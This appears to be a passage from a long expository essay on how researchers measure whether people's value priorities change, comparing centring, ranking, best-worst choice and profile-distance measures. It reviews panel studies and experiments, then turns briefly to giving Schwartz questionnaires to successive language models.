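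In *The Stability of Values and Value Systems*, a 1967 master's thesis that Rokeach supervised, Hollen had psychology students at Michigan State University rank Rokeach's values twice, seven weeks apart. Values near the top or bottom of a student's ranking were more stable than values in the middle. We should expect this if people know what they care about most and least but have only a vague idea of the order in between. The ranking method probably also explains part of the difference, since a value ranked first can only move down, while one in the middle can move either way.

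Hollen blamed most of the instability on the ranking task rather than on the students. Adding a short definition to each value, which should have made the task easier, made the rankings less consistent. So at least some apparent re-ranking is noise.

Rokeach's method made the problem worse because, unlike Schwartz's ratings, it didn't allow ties. A person who held two values equally still had to rank one above the other, so we shouldn't read much into a change in the order of those two.

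Near-ties are a good reason not to define a value system by order alone, but a weak reason to ignore priorities, because relative importance also includes how much more one value matters than another. Someone who gives security a weight of 0.51 and independence 0.49 is very similar to someone with the reverse weights, and quite different from someone who gives them 0.9 and 0.1, even though only the third person ranks them in the same order as the first.

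If a value system is defined by the weights a person gives to different values, sameness is a matter of degree. Everyone's weights shift from year to year, so a strict criterion would give everyone a new value system all the time. The Israeli voters show how hard it is to draw a line. Supporters of the two largest parties, Labour and Likud, both gave security their highest average rating and the welfare of others their second highest. The two groups' average ratings of each value differed by less than 0.6 on the nine-point scale. But self-direction came third for Labour voters and fifth for Likud voters, and tradition was somewhat more important to Likud voters. Their value systems are nearly the same compared with those of Mapam-Ratz voters and religious voters, which differ much more from each other, but the difference between Labour and Likud voters might still matter to someone trying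 to win an election.

Nickel thinks we should adjust our concepts of holding and changing a value to what we are trying to explain, a view he calls pragmatic. That seems right here. An employer who wants to know whether Marta will stay needs to know whether her weight on security has fallen below two thirds. An old friend might see no real change in her until it had fallen much further, and neither would be mistaken. Researchers can avoid some of this trouble by reporting how large a change is, using one of the several measures they have, instead of only saying whether values have changed.

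### A changed value and a changed value system

If Marta only re-ranks her values, she has the same values but a different value system. How different the system is depends on how much the relative importance of those values has changed. "Marta has changed her values" is false if it means that she has taken up or given up a goal, but it may well be true if it means that she now settles conflicts between her goals differently.

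In 1967, Hollen distinguished "value stability", the constancy of a single value, from "value system stability", the constancy of the whole system. Rokeach thought that a change in the importance of one value should change the whole hierarchy. In a forced ranking some other value must change too, because no value can move up unless another moves down. With ratings, a value can become more or less important without changing the order of the hierarchy.

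Suppose that Marta once rated security 6 and independence 5, and now rates them 6 and 7. If we asked whether security had become less important to her, she could truthfully say no. But she now chooses independence in cases where she used to choose security, so security has a different place in her value system even though she is as attached to it as before.

If both ratings had risen by one point instead, both values would have changed under Bardi and Goodwin's definition, but their relative importance would have stayed the same. The rise could still matter. Bardi and colleagues argue that someone who comes to care more about both conformity and self-direction will feel more torn when a boss makes an objectionable request, and more confused when a colleague gives in to one. The person might make the same choices as before but find them harder.

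A value can also change while the ratings stay the same. Suppose security meant a steady salary to Marta when she was 25, and a safe neighbourhood when she was 35 and had two children. If she rated it 6 both times and her other ratings also stayed the same, the questionnaire would show no change.

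## How answers become priorities, and how two profiles are compared

Once researchers have Marta's ratings, they need a way to turn them into priorities and a way to measure how far apart two sets of priorities are. Whether she seems to have changed can depend on the methods they choose.

### From ratings to centred scores

The European Social Survey uses the 21-item PVQ, which has three items for universalism and two for every other value. GESIS, a German social science institute, explains how to score it. The survey codes answers from 1 ("very much like me") to 6 ("not like me at all"), so the researcher first reverses them to make higher numbers mean greater importance. The researcher then averages the items for each value and subtracts the respondent's mean rating across all 21 items from each average.

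Suppose Marta's reversed answers to the two security items are 5 and 4, which gives her a raw score of 4.5. If her mean across all the items is 4.2, her centred score is 0.3, so security matters slightly more to her than her values do on average. Jonas might also score 4.5 for security but have a mean of 4.9. His centred score would be −0.4, because he rates his other values higher on average.

Schwartz recommends this correction because people use rating scales differently. Some rate nearly everything as highly important, while others stay near the middle. The correction also fits his view that behaviour depends on the relative importance of values. Researchers can also keep the raw scores and control for the mean rating statistically instead of subtracting it.

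Neither method changes how widely a person's ratings are spread. If one person's scores run from 1 to 6 and another's only from 3 to 5, Schwartz assumes the first person really distinguishes more sharply between values.

### What centring costs

Centred scores add up to about zero, or exactly zero if every value has the same number of items. So one value's score can't rise unless others fall.

A respondent who rates only four values, with benevolence at 5.0, self-direction at 4.8, security at 4.0 and power at 2.2, has a mean rating of 4.0 and centred scores of 1.0, 0.8, 0 and −1.8. If the rating of security alone rises by 0.9, the mean rises by a quarter of that, 0.225. Security's centred score then rises by only 0.675, and the other three centred scores each fall by 0.225, even though their ratings haven't changed. With ten values, the same change would lower each of the other nine centred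 scores by 0.09.

The fall in benevolence is real in the sense that benevolence has fallen relative to the other values. But its centred score alone doesn't show whether the respondent cared less about other people or more about something else. Centring could also make opposite values seem to move in opposite directions, an objection that Bardi and colleagues answer in their work on value change.

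Centring also removes the mean rating, which may contain useful information. Borg and Bardi suggest that people with high means may be more guided by values in general. In the 2012 European Social Survey, which had 54,673 respondents, people with higher mean ratings were more likely to feel that their lives had a sense of direction (a correlation of 0.22) and to feel positive about themselves (0.24). The correlation between self-direction and a sense of direction in life was 0.23 with raw scores but only 0.11 with centred ones. The correlation for security changed sign, from 0.07 to −0.08. Centring had much less effect on the correlation between tradition and being religious, which fell from 0.33 to 0.30.

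These correlations fit Borg and Bardi's idea, but they could also come from the response habit that centring is meant to correct. People who tend to choose high numbers will do so when rating both their values and their optimism, so the two sets of ratings will correlate even if values have nothing to do with optimism. Borg and Bardi leave open whether researchers should centre.

Rudnev (2021), in *Caveats of non-ipsatization of basic values*, tested centring on simulated data, where the true scores are known. When a common factor, such as a habit of giving high ratings, affected all the answers, centring made the scores more accurate unless the values themselves were consistently and positively correlated. Rudnev concludes that both centring and not centring can cause bias, and that no general advice is possible.

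The case for centring is stronger in research on whether priorities have changed than in research on wellbeing, because priorities are about relative importance. A researcher can still report the mean separately, so that readers can see whether the respondent's ratings rose or fell overall.

### Rating, ranking and best-worst choice

Researchers could avoid the problem by asking for priorities directly. Schwartz explains that ranking shows the relative importance of values and rating shows their absolute importance. But a full ranking doesn't show how far apart the values are. In the four-value example, benevolence ranks one place above self-direction and security ranks one place above power, but the first gap is 0.2 and the second is 1.8.

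Best-worst choice is a compromise in which respondents see a few values at a time and pick the most and least important in each set. The Australian children who chose between animations did this kind of task. Each value appears in several sets. To score a value, the researcher subtracts the number of times a person picked it as least important from the number of times they picked it as most important, then divides by the number of times it appeared. If a value appears six times and someone picks it as most important four times and least important once, it scores 0.5. Scores range from −1 to +1.

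Lee, Soutar and Louviere, in *An Alternative Approach to Measuring Schwartz's Values*, compared this method with the SVS. They randomly assigned 202 people from an online panel in Western Australia to the SVS and 404 to a best-worst task with eleven sets. Each option described one value with three SVS items, such as "successful, capable, ambitious" for achievement.

Benevolence ranked first and power last with both methods. In the SVS ratings, universalism, security, self-direction and conformity all averaged 4.36. In the best-worst task, self-direction scored 0.18, universalism and conformity 0.13, and security 0.06. Different people completed each version, so we shouldn't give much weight to those small gaps. The best-worst version took 12 minutes less on average.

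Lee and colleagues also asked how often people did twenty things, two for each value, which gave 200 correlations between values and behaviours. With raw SVS scores, 111 of these were statistically significant, but 86 of the 111 linked a value to behaviour that should express a different value. These mismatches fell to 20 when the researchers controlled for each person's mean ratings, and the best-worst task produced 28. This is good evidence that raw ratings contain a general tendency that obscures the differences between values, and that correcting for it works about as well as asking people to choose.

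Best-worst choice doesn't measure how much a person cares about the values overall, although Lee and colleagues count it as an advantage that the method needs no correction and so loses no information. Every set adds one "most" and one "least", so the counts always balance, and a person who cares passionately about all ten values could give the same answers as someone who cares little about any of them. One respondent's scores are also coarse, because the score for a value that appears six times can only change in steps of a sixth.

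Schwartz later helped develop a best-worst questionnaire for the 19 narrower values. Lee, Sneddon and colleagues tested it in three studies, with 784, 439 and 383 people, and found support for the refined theory (*Testing and Extending Schwartz Refined Value Theory Using a Best–Worst Scaling Approach*, 2019). The circle of 19 values is therefore unlikely to be just a product of the PVQ's question format.

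### Two meanings of "rank order"

Researchers use the phrase "rank order" for two different comparisons. Rank-order stability concerns the order of people on a single value. Kovač, Portelas and colleagues (2024) illustrate it in *Stick to your Role!* with the question "Does Jack always value Tradition more than Jane does?" Profile stability, which they call ipsative stability, concerns the order of values within one person, for example whether Jack always values tradition more than benevolence. Bardi and colleagues define rank-order change as a change in the order of people, but also compare the rank order of values within each person.

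Either kind of stability can be perfect when the other is absent. Suppose Marta rates security 6 and self-direction 4, while Jonas rates them 5 and 3. A year later, Marta's ratings are 5 and 3 and Jonas's are 6 and 4. Each has kept the same order of values, with security first, but Jonas now rates both values higher than Marta does.

Now suppose Marta rates security 5 and self-direction 4, Jonas rates them 4 and 3, and both then raise self-direction by 2 points. Marta still scores higher than Jonas on each value, so their rank order hasn't changed. But both now put self-direction first. A study that reported only high rank-order stability would miss this change in their priorities.

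Whether a person's priorities have changed is a question about profile stability. So is whether priorities differ between two versions of a language model, since there may be no group of respondents to rank. Kovač and colleagues created such groups by having each model play different characters, including 60 from Tolkien's books, and checked whether the characters kept their order on each value when the topic of conversation changed.

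### Two ways to compare profiles

The Spearman correlation compares the order of the values in two profiles. To calculate it, rank the values in each profile, find how many places each value has moved, and square and add those numbers. If *d* is the number of places a value has moved and *k* is the number of values, then, provided there are no ties:

Spearman correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of *d*²) / (*k*(*k*² − 1))

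The result is 1 if the order is the same and −1 if it has reversed completely.

The squared distance is calculated from the scores themselves, by squaring the difference between each value's old and new scores and adding up the squares. It is 0 if no score has changed, and its maximum is set only by the rating scale.

The squared distance also divides neatly into a change of level and a change of priorities. Call the average change across the values *m*, which is the difference between the two profile means. Each value's change is then *m* plus a remainder *e*, the change in its centred score. Squaring *m* + *e* for every value and adding up gives *km*², plus 2*m* times the sum of the remainders, plus the sum of *e*². The remainders add up to zero, so the middle term disappears, leaving:

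squared distance = *k* × (difference in means)² + squared distance between the centred profiles

When security alone rose by 0.9, the squared distance was 0.81. The mean rose by 0.225, so the level part is 4 × 0.225², or about 0.20, and the remaining 0.61 is a change of priorities. The formula is exact when researchers centre on the mean of the scores they are comparing, but slightly off when they centre on the mean of all the PVQ items, because universalism has an extra item.

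### Four changes to one profile

The table starts from the same four scores as before and shows four ways they might look on a second occasion.

| | Benevolence | Self-direction | Security | Power | Spearman correlation | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First occasion | 5.0 | 4.8 | 4.0 | 2.2 | | |
| Everything rises by 0.5 | 5.5 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 2.7 | 1 | 1.00 |
| A near-tie swaps | 4.8 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 2.2 | 0.8 | 0.08 |
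| Security overtakes benevolence | 4.1 | 4.8 | 4.9 | 2.2 | 0.2 | 1.62 |
| Benevolence and power move apart | 5.9 | 4.8 | 4.0 | 1.3 | 1 | 1.62 |

When every score rises by half a point, the respondent's priorities stay the same. The Spearman correlation is 1, as it should be, but the squared distance is 1.00, over twelve times as large as when the near-tie swaps. All of that distance comes from the change in level (4 × 0.5² = 1), and the distance between the centred profiles is 0. Raw squared distance is therefore a very misleading measure of a change in priorities here. In the other three rows the mean stays at 4.0, so the whole distance is a change of priorities.

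The Spearman correlation exaggerates the swap between two nearly tied values. Benevolence and self-direction each move one place, so the squared rank changes add up to 2 and the correlation falls to 0.8. That is the smallest possible fall when four values are ranked without ties. Swapping two neighbours in a list of ten would give 0.99, so a correlation of 0.8 indicates more reordering among ten values than among four. The squared distance, 0.08, better reflects how little the priorities have changed.

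When security overtakes benevolence, both measures show a substantial change. Security and benevolence each move two places, which lowers the Spearman correlation to 0.2. This respondent used to put other people's welfare well above safety and now puts safety well above other people's welfare.

The change in the last row does not show up in a ranking at all. Benevolence was 2.8 points above power and is now 4.6 above it, but the order of the values is the same. If the gap between two values affects what someone does when those values conflict, this person should now be less willing to sacrifice a friend's interests for a promotion. Yet the Spearman correlation is 1, as it would be if the respondent had given identical answers both times.

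The squared distance registers this change but gives the same figure, 1.62, as when security overtook benevolence. It adds up the sizes of the changes in the scores, regardless of which values rose and which fell. It also treats all values alike, so a shift from security to conformity, which are neighbours on the circle, counts as much as an equal shift from security to self-direction.

Pearson correlation, which uses scores instead of ranks, doesn't solve the problem. It is 0.99 both when the two nearly tied values swap places and when benevolence and power move apart. It is still 0.83 when security overtakes benevolence, largely because power is far below everything else on both occasions. Most people put power last, so two value profiles can have a high Pearson correlation even when their other priorities differ.

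It is therefore best to report the change in the mean, the distance between the centred profiles and the Spearman correlation together, along with all the scores, which take up little space because there are only ten values.

### How much difference to expect anyway

None of these measures shows whether a difference is more than noise. If Marta filled in the same questionnaire again next week, she would probably give some different answers without having changed her priorities. The squared distance would then be above zero, because squared differences can't cancel out, and any swap in the ranking would pull the Spearman correlation below 1. Researchers should therefore compare the difference between two profiles with the difference they get by repeating the measurement when they have no reason to expect a change.

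Schwartz reports two studies in which students filled in the PVQ twice. In Israel, where the interval was two weeks, the correlations between first and second scores ranged from 0.66 for self-direction to 0.88 for security. In Germany, where it was six weeks, they ranged from 0.62 for benevolence to 0.82 for achievement. Bardi and colleagues cite typical correlations of around 0.90 over a month and 0.60 over two years for people who weren't going through any particular life change.

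Individual scores can change a lot between two occasions even when they correlate at 0.8. If the scores have a standard deviation of *s* on both occasions and correlate at *r*, the changes have a standard deviation of *s* × √(2(1 − *r*)). Israeli students' benevolence scores had a standard deviation of 0.86 and a two-week correlation of 0.82, so the standard deviation of the changes would be about 0.5 points. For self-direction it would be about 0.7. These estimates are rough because the standard deviations and correlations may come from different groups of students, but they suggest that a swap caused by two shifts of 0.2 is no evidence that a person has changed.

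It also casts doubt on the larger changes in the table. By the same calculation, the expected squared distance for these four values after two weeks is about 1.4. If the values shift independently of one another, about a quarter of that is a change of level, which leaves 1.1 for priorities. The 1.62 is therefore not much more than we should expect from an ordinary student retested after two weeks, even though it is much larger than 0.08.

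The same shift would be much stronger evidence of change if it appeared in a group's average, because individual fluctuations mostly cancel out. With 100 people, the squared distance expected from these fluctuations falls from 1.4 to about 0.014. But the shift still wouldn't show which members of the group had changed.

Language models need the same check. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) gives three reasons why a model's answers to the same prompt can vary: randomness in how it picks words, small differences in the computer's arithmetic, and unannounced updates by the provider. Repeated runs are still necessary when the temperature, which controls the randomness, is set to zero.

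Repeating one prompt may not be enough, either. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) separates variation in a model's choices between runs of the same prompt from variation when irrelevant details of the prompt change. If a model always gives one answer to one wording and a different answer to another, repeating either prompt alone would make its values look more settled than they are.

*Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) proposes reporting a difference between two models' average results only if it is larger than the sum of their ranges over repeated runs. Suppose one model version's security score runs from 4.0 to 4.3 over five runs, and another's from 4.4 to 4.8. The averages differ by about 0.45, but the ranges add up to 0.7, so the difference would not be reported even though the scores don't overlap.

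The rule is deliberately strict. Adding runs can widen the ranges but never narrow them, so collecting more data makes a real difference harder to report. An ordinary statistical test becomes more sensitive with more data, so *Beyond Leaderboards* adds one for cases with enough independent runs.

The same approach works for whole profiles. A researcher can give each model version the questionnaire many times, then calculate the centred squared distance between pairs of runs from the same version and between pairs from different versions. If the distances between versions are no larger than those within them, the results are no evidence that the versions have different priorities, even if their average rankings differ.

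## Studies that follow people over time

To find out whether people have re-ranked their values, researchers have to give them the same questionnaire again months or years later, because surveys that compare people of different ages can't show whether any of them has changed. Bardi and colleagues retested four groups and published the results in 2009. They asked whether values change and whether a change in one value brings predictable changes in the others.

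The researchers expected that, over time, a rise in one value would go with smaller rises in its neighbours on the circle and falls in its opposites. If Marta comes to care more about both independence and security, every job offer that sets the two against each other becomes harder to decide on, which gives her a reason to care less about one of them. But a year of ordinary life can contain a promotion, a bereavement and a move abroad, each pushing up a different value, so the changes could easily have followed no order at all.

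### How values change together

| Group | Interval | Questionnaire | Correlations between first and second scores | Values whose changes were out of place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 811 pupils at seven German schools and one Czech school, average age 15 | 9 months | PVQ | 0.58 to 0.68 | Power and achievement swapped; universalism and benevolence swapped |
| 129 first-year students at the University of Kent | 1 year | SVS | 0.50 to 0.70 | Universalism and benevolence swapped; achievement near the centre |
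| 119 first-year students at the University of Kent | 3 months | SVS | 0.48 to 0.76 | Universalism and benevolence swapped; stimulation near tradition and conformity |
| 135 Australian adults aged 18 to 67 | 2 years | Best-worst choice | 0.26 to 0.58 | Hedonism swapped with achievement and power; part of universalism near security |

For each person, Bardi and colleagues subtracted the first score on each value from the second. They then mapped these changes much as Schwartz had mapped ratings, placing two values close together if their scores tended to rise and fall together. In all four groups, the changes formed roughly the same circle as the values. People who came to care more about universalism, for instance, tended to become less concerned with power and achievement.

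Most of the exceptions are swaps between neighbours, which are also common in single surveys. Two are harder to dismiss. Among the students retested after three months, those who came to care more about hedonism tended to become less interested in stimulation (a correlation of −0.26), although the two values are neighbours. Among the Australians, concern for peace, equality and social justice tended to rise and fall with concern for security (0.17), although the two are some distance apart on the circle. Bardi and colleagues suggest that people may experience both concerns as greater involvement in society, at least in the short run.

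Universalism and benevolence swapped places in three of the four groups because when universalism rose, self-direction, its neighbour on the other side, tended to fall. Bardi and colleagues guess, but didn't test, that someone who starts to care about the environment may notice the inconvenience first and only later see what the goal has in common with thinking for oneself.

The pattern is fairly loose. A two-dimensional map captured between 33 and 36 per cent of the variation in people's changes, and it would have captured about 20 per cent even if the changes were unrelated. If we learn that Marta has come to care more about independence, we have only a hint about what has happened to her other values.

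Group averages moved much less than individual scores did. Over their first year, the Kent students' centred scores for power rose by 0.23 points on average, but the typical student's score moved up or down by 0.89 points. Some of that movement is noise, and the rest is change that partly cancels out in the average because some students came to care more about power and others less.

### Does centring force the trade-off?

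Bardi and colleagues used centred scores for the three groups of pupils and students. Centring makes some values fall whenever others rise, so a critic could say that the method produced the trade-offs.

They reply that centring requires some values to fall but doesn't determine which. This is a good reply, and a short calculation strengthens it. If people's ratings of ten values changed independently and by similar amounts, centring would produce a correlation of about −0.11 between the changes in every pair of values, neighbours and opposites alike. Centring could therefore explain why changes in different values tend to be negatively correlated, but not why neighbours rise together or why the strongest negative correlations are between opposites.

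Bardi and colleagues' other reply is that they repeated the analysis using changes in each person's ranking of the values, which centring doesn't affect. They mapped the values twice, once letting the computer put them anywhere and once keeping each of the four broad groups of values in its own region, and compared how well the two maps fitted the data. The restriction made little difference in three of the samples and a larger one among the students retested after three months. But this doesn't fully answer the objection, because rankings also force trade-offs, as does the best-worst choice method they used in Australia. Ratings without centring would be a better test. In a footnote, they describe the results from uncentred changes as promising, although the three smaller samples caused errors in the calculation.

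### Life events

The Australians also reported which of 33 major events had happened to them during the two years. Each event carried points for how much it was likely to change a person's life, from 100 for the death of a spouse to 20 for a change of school. People with more points tended to change their values more (a correlation of 0.25). Older people tended to change theirs slightly less (−0.15), but this difference was no longer statistically significant once Bardi and colleagues took life events into account.

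A correlation of 0.25 leaves most of the differences between people unexplained, and it doesn't show that the events came first. A divorce or a new career can result from a change in priorities as well as cause one, whereas bereavement happens to people whatever their values.

People who experienced more life events also did not change their values in a common direction. Tradition was the only single value that changed more in people with more life events, and it rose for some and fell for others. Bardi and colleagues speculate that a shock can lead one person towards religion and another away from it.

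### Priorities that don't fit together

If caring a lot about two opposing values makes life harder, people who do so should be the most likely to change their priorities. *Value incoherence precedes value change* (Daniel, Bardi and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 7,126 children and adolescents in 13 groups from Australia, Israel, Italy, Poland, Portugal and Switzerland. Participants reported their values two to six times, at intervals of three months to two years. The youngest groups were about six years old at the start, and the younger children responded to pictures or short animations instead of written descriptions.

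Daniel and colleagues used unfolding, the method that puts people and values on the same map, and calculated how badly each child's first set of answers fitted the circle. A child who cared equally about obedience and independence, but much more about achievement than about power, would fit badly. They measured the fit against both Schwartz's theoretical circle and the circle that best described the child's own group.

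Children whose priorities fitted the circle of values badly at the start changed more afterwards. Of 88 correlations between misfit and later change, 80 were positive and statistically significant. The combined correlations ranged from 0.29 to 0.40 when misfit was measured against the group's own circle, but only from 0.15 to 0.20 when it was measured against the theoretical circle. Age made almost no difference, although younger children's priorities were less coherent at the start.

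Daniel and colleagues leave open why this happens. Children may find conflicting priorities uncomfortable, or be unable to act on two competing goals at once. They may also be absorbing the more coherent priorities of the people around them. Or the incoherence may be a sign that one value has already changed and the others have yet to follow.

Another explanation is that some children answered carelessly or didn't understand the task. Their first answers would then fit the circle badly, and their next answers would differ from the first, even if their priorities had stayed the same. This may account for part of the result, because the correlations were higher for the difference between two sessions (0.20 to 0.40) than for trends across three or more (0.15 to 0.29), which a single careless session affects less. But the link didn't disappear for the longer trends, so carelessness probably doesn't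 explain all of it.

### How much adults change

Psychologists long assumed that values settle in early adulthood. Testing this requires a panel, a group of people whom researchers survey repeatedly for years. *Individual and generational value change in an adult population* (Leijen, van Herk and Bardi, 2022) followed 1,599 Dutch people aged 16 to 84 in 2008 who answered all seven surveys up to 2020. The surveys used Rokeach's list of values, from which Leijen and colleagues constructed nine of Schwartz's ten values.

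They compared each person's 2008 ranking with that person's 2020 ranking. The Spearman correlations had a mean of 0.61 and a median of 0.70. With nine values, a correlation of 0.70 is roughly what we would get if nearly every value moved two places. Millennials, the youngest generation, had the lowest average (0.48) and baby boomers the highest (0.64).

The correlation of 0.61 overstates how much of their own particular ranking people kept. Most people rank benevolence high and power low, so even two strangers' rankings would tend to correlate. One person's correlation was −0.97, an almost complete reversal. That person's values may have changed radically, but reading the scale backwards on one occasion would produce the same figure.

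Leijen and colleagues also used correlations to measure how far people kept their order relative to one another on each value. The average correlation was only 0.44 over twelve years, but it was already down to 0.53 between 2008 and 2009. If that first drop had come from lasting changes, and people had gone on changing at the same pace, the correlation after twelve years would have been close to zero. Most of the instability therefore seems to be noise and passing fluctuations, with some slow, lasting change.

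Smallenbroek and Stanciu (2024), in *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults*, point to the same conclusion, although they stress change more. They used the same panel but included 10,860 people aged 25 to 70, many of whom had missed some surveys. About half of the variation in value scores was between people, and half was within the same person over time. They take this as evidence that values are not fixed after youth. Yet individual trends over the years accounted for only 1 to 2 per cent of the variation. The rest of the variation within people includes careless answers and could also include real changes that later reversed.

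Average trends were slow too. The fastest was in universalism, which rose by 0.021 standard deviations a year, or less than a quarter of a standard deviation over the study's eleven years. Smallenbroek and Stanciu also found that people rated all the values lower when unemployment was high and higher when the economy was growing, which is a change in the level of the ratings rather than in priorities.

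*Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues, 2023) analysed two German panels that cover longer periods. One followed 242 peace activists and sympathisers from 1999 to 2017, as their average age rose from 28 to 46. The other followed 7,833 members of the general population from 1990 to 2016, as their average age rose from 21 to 45, but only 22 per cent of them gave answers spanning the whole period. The table shows the estimated changes divided by the spread of scores in the first survey, which makes the two panels easier to compare.

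| Broad value | Peace activists, 18 years | General population without higher education, 26 years |
|---|---|---|
| Self-transcendence | +0.2 standard deviations | +0.3 |
| Self-enhancement | −0.1 | −0.7 |
| Conservation | +0.4 | +0.6 |
| Openness to change | 0 (fell, then recovered) | −0.7 |

In the general population, each broad value moved in the opposite direction to the one across from it on the circle. Smallenbroek and colleagues calculated these trends from uncentred ratings, so centring can't explain the pattern. The activists fit it less well, because conservation rose while openness to change ended where it began.

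It is less clear what the larger panel measured, because it wasn't designed for Schwartz's theory. Its two items for conservation were having a happy partnership and having children. People often become more interested in both between 21 and 45, but this doesn't necessarily make them more attached to order or custom. Smallenbroek and colleagues checked the items against the PVQ in a separate survey of 1,027 Germans and found conservation in the right region of the map, but closest to an item about modesty.

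Single surveys left open whether older people have different priorities because they have aged or because they grew up in a different time. The panels suggest that both matter. Leijen and colleagues found that younger generations gave more importance to hedonism, but no generation changed its view of hedonism over the twelve years, so a generational difference is the likelier explanation. In the youngest group, however, scores for stimulation fell by a little over half a point on a seven-point scale, and security became more important. Smallenbroek and Stanciu used a different statistical model and attributed most differences between age groups to age. Twelve years of data can't settle the question, because nobody in the panel has been observed at both 25 and 65.

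### Two routes to a changed priority

Panel studies show that people's value priorities change but provide little evidence about the causes. Bardi and Goodwin propose two ways this change can begin, both triggered by something in a person's surroundings.

On the automatic route, a cue brings a value to mind without the person noticing. In one hypothetical example, a woman from a culture that puts the group first has recently moved to a more individualistic country. Her flatmate invites her to a spa, and because the invitation is in the local language, it brings to mind enjoyment rather than worries about the cost. She doesn't resist the influence because she isn't aware of it. On the effortful route, something prompts a person to think about a value and question how important it should be. People seldom do this, and many have never worked out why they hold their values, so they may have no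 arguments ready when someone challenges them. But they can also resist, because they know their values are being challenged.

The first effect of either route usually fades, because the person's long-established priorities still shape how they see things. The change usually lasts only if the cue or challenge recurs. One afternoon at a spa won't alter the newcomer's values, but hearing the language every day for years might. Occasionally a single episode is enough, if the person thinks about it so much that they connect the value with many parts of their life.

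Bardi and Goodwin list five things that can set off these processes: cues, adaptation to new circumstances, identification with a new group, the wish to be consistent, and direct persuasion. They expect persuasion to be among the less effective, because people resist it. Adaptation generally leads people to care more about what their situation rewards and less about what they can't have. As an example, they cite a study in which employees whose jobs required them to direct their own work had become more self-directed in outlook ten years later. Security is an exception, because people who feel unsafe care more about safety.

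This is plausible but hard to refute. If Marta takes the freelance contract, she may come to value independence more, because her work now rewards it, or security more, because her income is now uncertain. The theory can explain either result afterwards but doesn't predict which one will occur.

### Shifting priorities on purpose

Unlike panel studies, experiments can show that something caused a change. *Changing Personal Values through Value-Manipulation Tasks* (Russo, Danioni and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 25 experiments that tried to change how important people found certain values. Most succeeded to some degree, and the effect sizes, where reported, were small to medium.

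Gregory Maio and colleagues ran the experiment most relevant to the circle, with 175 British students. The students ranked their values and then saw an invented ranking that they believed was the average of their peers' rankings. Each experimental group saw a different one of the four broad values at the top. The students compared this ranking with their own, read a short essay praising the favoured value and wrote about why their peers might esteem it. The favoured value became more important to them, and the opposite value became less important. Since the researchers had tried to change only one value in each group, the fall in its opposite is good evidence that the two are connected.

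Other methods were gentler. In Germany, adolescents watched scenes from *Into the Wild*, a film about a young man who gives up his possessions and leaves for the Alaskan wilderness. Afterwards they gave more importance to stimulation, self-direction and universalism, and less to conservation. In Israel, Sharon Arieli and colleagues gave students a half-hour session on benevolence. The students read about the benefits of helping others, ticked off kind things they had done, recalled one in detail and wrote an essay to persuade others that benevolence matters. The importance they gave to other people's welfare rose by about half a standard deviation relative to students who had a similar session on personality.

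It is less clear whether these changes last. Only two of the 25 experiments looked for effects weeks or months later, according to Russo and colleagues. Arieli's group still found an effect after four weeks in an experiment with 58 students. In a Japanese experiment, participants imagined how they would feel if they fulfilled each of their values, and then rated the values as more important. Three months later, only environmental protection, social justice and social order were still rated higher than before. Russo and colleagues suspect that political debate in Japan at the time may have helped keep those ratings higher.

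Even the immediate effects may be smaller than they appear. A student who has just written an essay in favour of kindness can guess what the researcher hopes to see on the next questionnaire. Most participants were undergraduates, and journals are less likely to publish experiments that find no effect, as Russo and colleagues acknowledge. A change in behaviour would be stronger evidence, and Arieli's group did find that students were more willing to help after the session.

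### After 11 September 2001

Markku Verkasalo, Robin Goodwin and Irina Bezmenova compared the values of Finnish schoolchildren and university students surveyed before the attacks of 11 September 2001 with those of similar groups surveyed afterwards. According to Bardi and Goodwin, security was more important and stimulation less important in the later groups. These two values are on opposite sides of Schwartz's circle, so even this sudden shift followed the circle's structure. Bardi and colleagues add that the importance of security later returned to its earlier level.

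The groups contained different people, so the study can't show that any particular student changed. But suppose a student called Aino followed the pattern in the averages. She ranked stimulation above security, reversed the two for a few months, and then went back to her earlier ranking. Did her values change twice, or not at all?

Rokeach would presumably have said that Aino's values did not change at all, because he required a value to be enduring. Bardi and Goodwin would say that they changed twice. They argue that questionnaire answers reflect how important the values are to the person at that moment, so a brief shift is real but temporary. They also suggest thinking of a person's values as varying around an average, with some people varying more than others. In that case, Aino's answers moved away from her average for a while, but the average may have stayed the same.

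Aino's answers could also have changed without any change in what she cares about, just as Marta's inheritance changed her choice of job but not her priorities. Aino may always have cared a great deal about safety but given it little thought while she had it. If so, the attacks revealed a priority she already had, and she would answer in the same way whenever she felt threatened. The return to the earlier level fits this account and Bardi and Goodwin's equally well, since they would expect security to become less important to her once the threat had receded.

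How long a shift has to last to count as a change of values depends on what we want to know, as does how large it has to be. If Aino had to decide in October 2001 whether to spend a year travelling, her priorities that month would predict her decision better than her average priorities over ten years. Still, it seems most accurate to say that her priorities changed temporarily and that she didn't acquire a new value system.

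Researchers can draw this distinction only if they survey people at least three times. Someone who compared August with October 2001 would have seen a rise in security values and had no way of knowing that it would pass. Bardi and colleagues accept that their own four studies have the same limitation, since each had only two surveys.

### Changed priorities, same circle

Nearly all the changes in these studies are changes in how important people find values they already recognise. The researchers defined this re-ranking as value change before they collected any data, so it isn't one of their findings. Someone who thinks of values as commitments could accept every correlation and still say that people in the Dutch and German panels kept their values for decades while adjusting their priorities.

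Changes in priorities mostly follow the circle. Someone who judges sameness by structure would therefore likewise have to say that hardly any of these adults changed their value systems, even those whose priorities in 2020 were very different from those in 2008. A criterion based on how far priorities have moved, and for how long, avoids that result and gives researchers something to explain, such as why people with eventful lives change more. That is a reason to find the criterion useful, but it doesn't make other uses of the word wrong.

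## Surveys of successive language models

A panel study of language models would give the same Schwartz questionnaire to each successive release in a family and check whether the ranking of values had changed. Most researchers have instead surveyed many models at about the same time. Such a survey shows how models differ, and it may include several releases from one company, but it takes more work to tell whether a later version has different priorities from the one it replaced.

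### Schwartz's questionnaires on language models

*GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) compares fourteen earlier tests of models' values or cultural leanings, several of which use Schwartz's theory. In 2024 Kovač and colleagues gave the 40-item PVQ to 21 models. When the models weren't playing a character, their profile stability across conversations ranged from 0.17 to 0.84. In 2025 Rozen and colleagues gave the 57-item PVQ to six models and compared the resulting map of values with one from 53,472 people. The models reproduced the human circle only when prompted in one particular way.

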